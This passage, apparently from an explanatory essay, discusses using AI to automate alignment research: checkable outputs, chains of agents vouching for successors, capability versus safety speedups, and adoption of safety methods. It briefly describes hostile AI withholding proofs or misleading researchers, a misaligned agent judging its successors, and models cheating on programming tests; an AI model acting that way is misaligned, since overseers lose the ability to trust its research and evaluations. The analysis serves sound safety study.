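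The third option works best where output is easiest to check. A hostile AI can refuse to find a proof, but it can't get a false one past a sound checker. People can repeat important experiments on separate systems, which takes more work but catches many tricks. Conceptual work offers little protection. Carlsmith asks whether a team of Einsteins could have led the rest of physics to accept a false theory while other physicists were watching for it. Nobody knows, but experiments would have limited how far they could mislead the others.

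### Whether alignment has to come first

If Leahy and colleagues are right that the plan contains an "ordering error", the plan assumes a solution to the problem it is supposed to solve.

The objection succeeds against a plan to ask an untrusted superintelligence how to make itself safe. It is weaker against a gradual approach, because people don't need to solve the whole problem before using a limited system under supervision. They already trust AI to write code that they test. Each generation of AI could help people align one that is only slightly stronger, as Sonnet 5 did in the trial with Opus 4.8. Carlsmith concedes that people and weaker AI have to provide the help needed to build the first fully capable automated researchers, since otherwise the reasoning would be circular.

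A weakness of the gradual approach is that errors accumulate. Bowkis and colleagues describe a chain in which the first agent helps to show that the second is safe, the second helps with the third, and so on. If each step had a 3% chance of wrongly approving a misaligned agent, the chance of at least one mistake in ten steps would be about 26%. After the first mistake, a misaligned agent would be helping to judge its successors, so later mistakes would become more likely. A short chain is safer, so people could use one to reach systems good enough for defence and research, then stop until they had better evidence.

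### What capability research gains from the same help

AI may help capability research more than safety research. Developers can train a model, measure its ability, adjust the method and try again. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can measure alignment as directly, because that would mean giving an AI the chance to do serious harm and seeing whether it did.

Slow experiments make the difference larger. In 48 hours, one of Chen and colleagues' agents could complete at most 96 half-hour training runs. If a failure appears only after an AI has worked by itself for two days, the same agent has time for only one test. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, even if it never stops improving.

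Carlsmith answers that capability researchers have trouble with evaluation too. Models that cheat on programming tests are bad for business, and a company that wants AI to cure cancer must be able to tell good research from bad. Companies therefore have strong commercial reasons to solve problems that safety researchers also face. But he admits that the solutions might arrive too late, after AI has made capability research much faster.

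The balance also depends on developers' choices. Suppose AI makes capability research three times as fast and safety research only twice as fast. Safety researchers would then get two-thirds as much done between generations as they did without AI. Developers could make up the difference by giving safety research 50% more people and computers, if output grows in proportion, or by building new generations more slowly. Neither choice requires more capable AI, but both would put a company at a disadvantage in a race.

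### Whether other developers would use the results

If the research produces a reliable way to align powerful AI, that method would protect the world only from systems whose developers use it. In the earlier illustration, a hundred actors each have a 0.5% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 39% a year. If 90 of them adopt a method that removes nine-tenths of their own risk, the total falls to about 9%, and more than half of that comes from the ten who did not adopt it.

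Even universal adoption might not be enough. Herd argues that an aligned AI will also help an owner who wants to do harm. If half of each actor's risk comes from deliberate misuse, a perfect alignment method that all hundred actors adopt still leaves a risk of about 22% a year. Safety research can remove accidents, but stopping misuse requires defences, restrictions on who has powerful AI, or both.

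Whether careful developers adopt a safety method will depend largely on how much it costs and how much it reduces their models' speed and capability. A company has its own reasons to want AI that doesn't deceive it, so it will probably adopt a method voluntarily if it is cheap and does little harm to performance. The Sonnet 5 trial is encouraging because it used only 2,400 examples, and almost any developer could afford to train on that many. A method that made models much slower or less capable would spread only if governments required it and could check compliance. Even a cheap method can fail with open models, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain the model and may undo the protection.

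A developer with a safe and capable system could use it to strengthen everybody's defences against actors who ignored the developer's safety method. Research can also help if it finds no such method. Carlsmith notes that automated research might produce evidence that the alignment problem is too hard to solve in the time available, and a government could treat that as a reason to stop without adopting anybody's training method.
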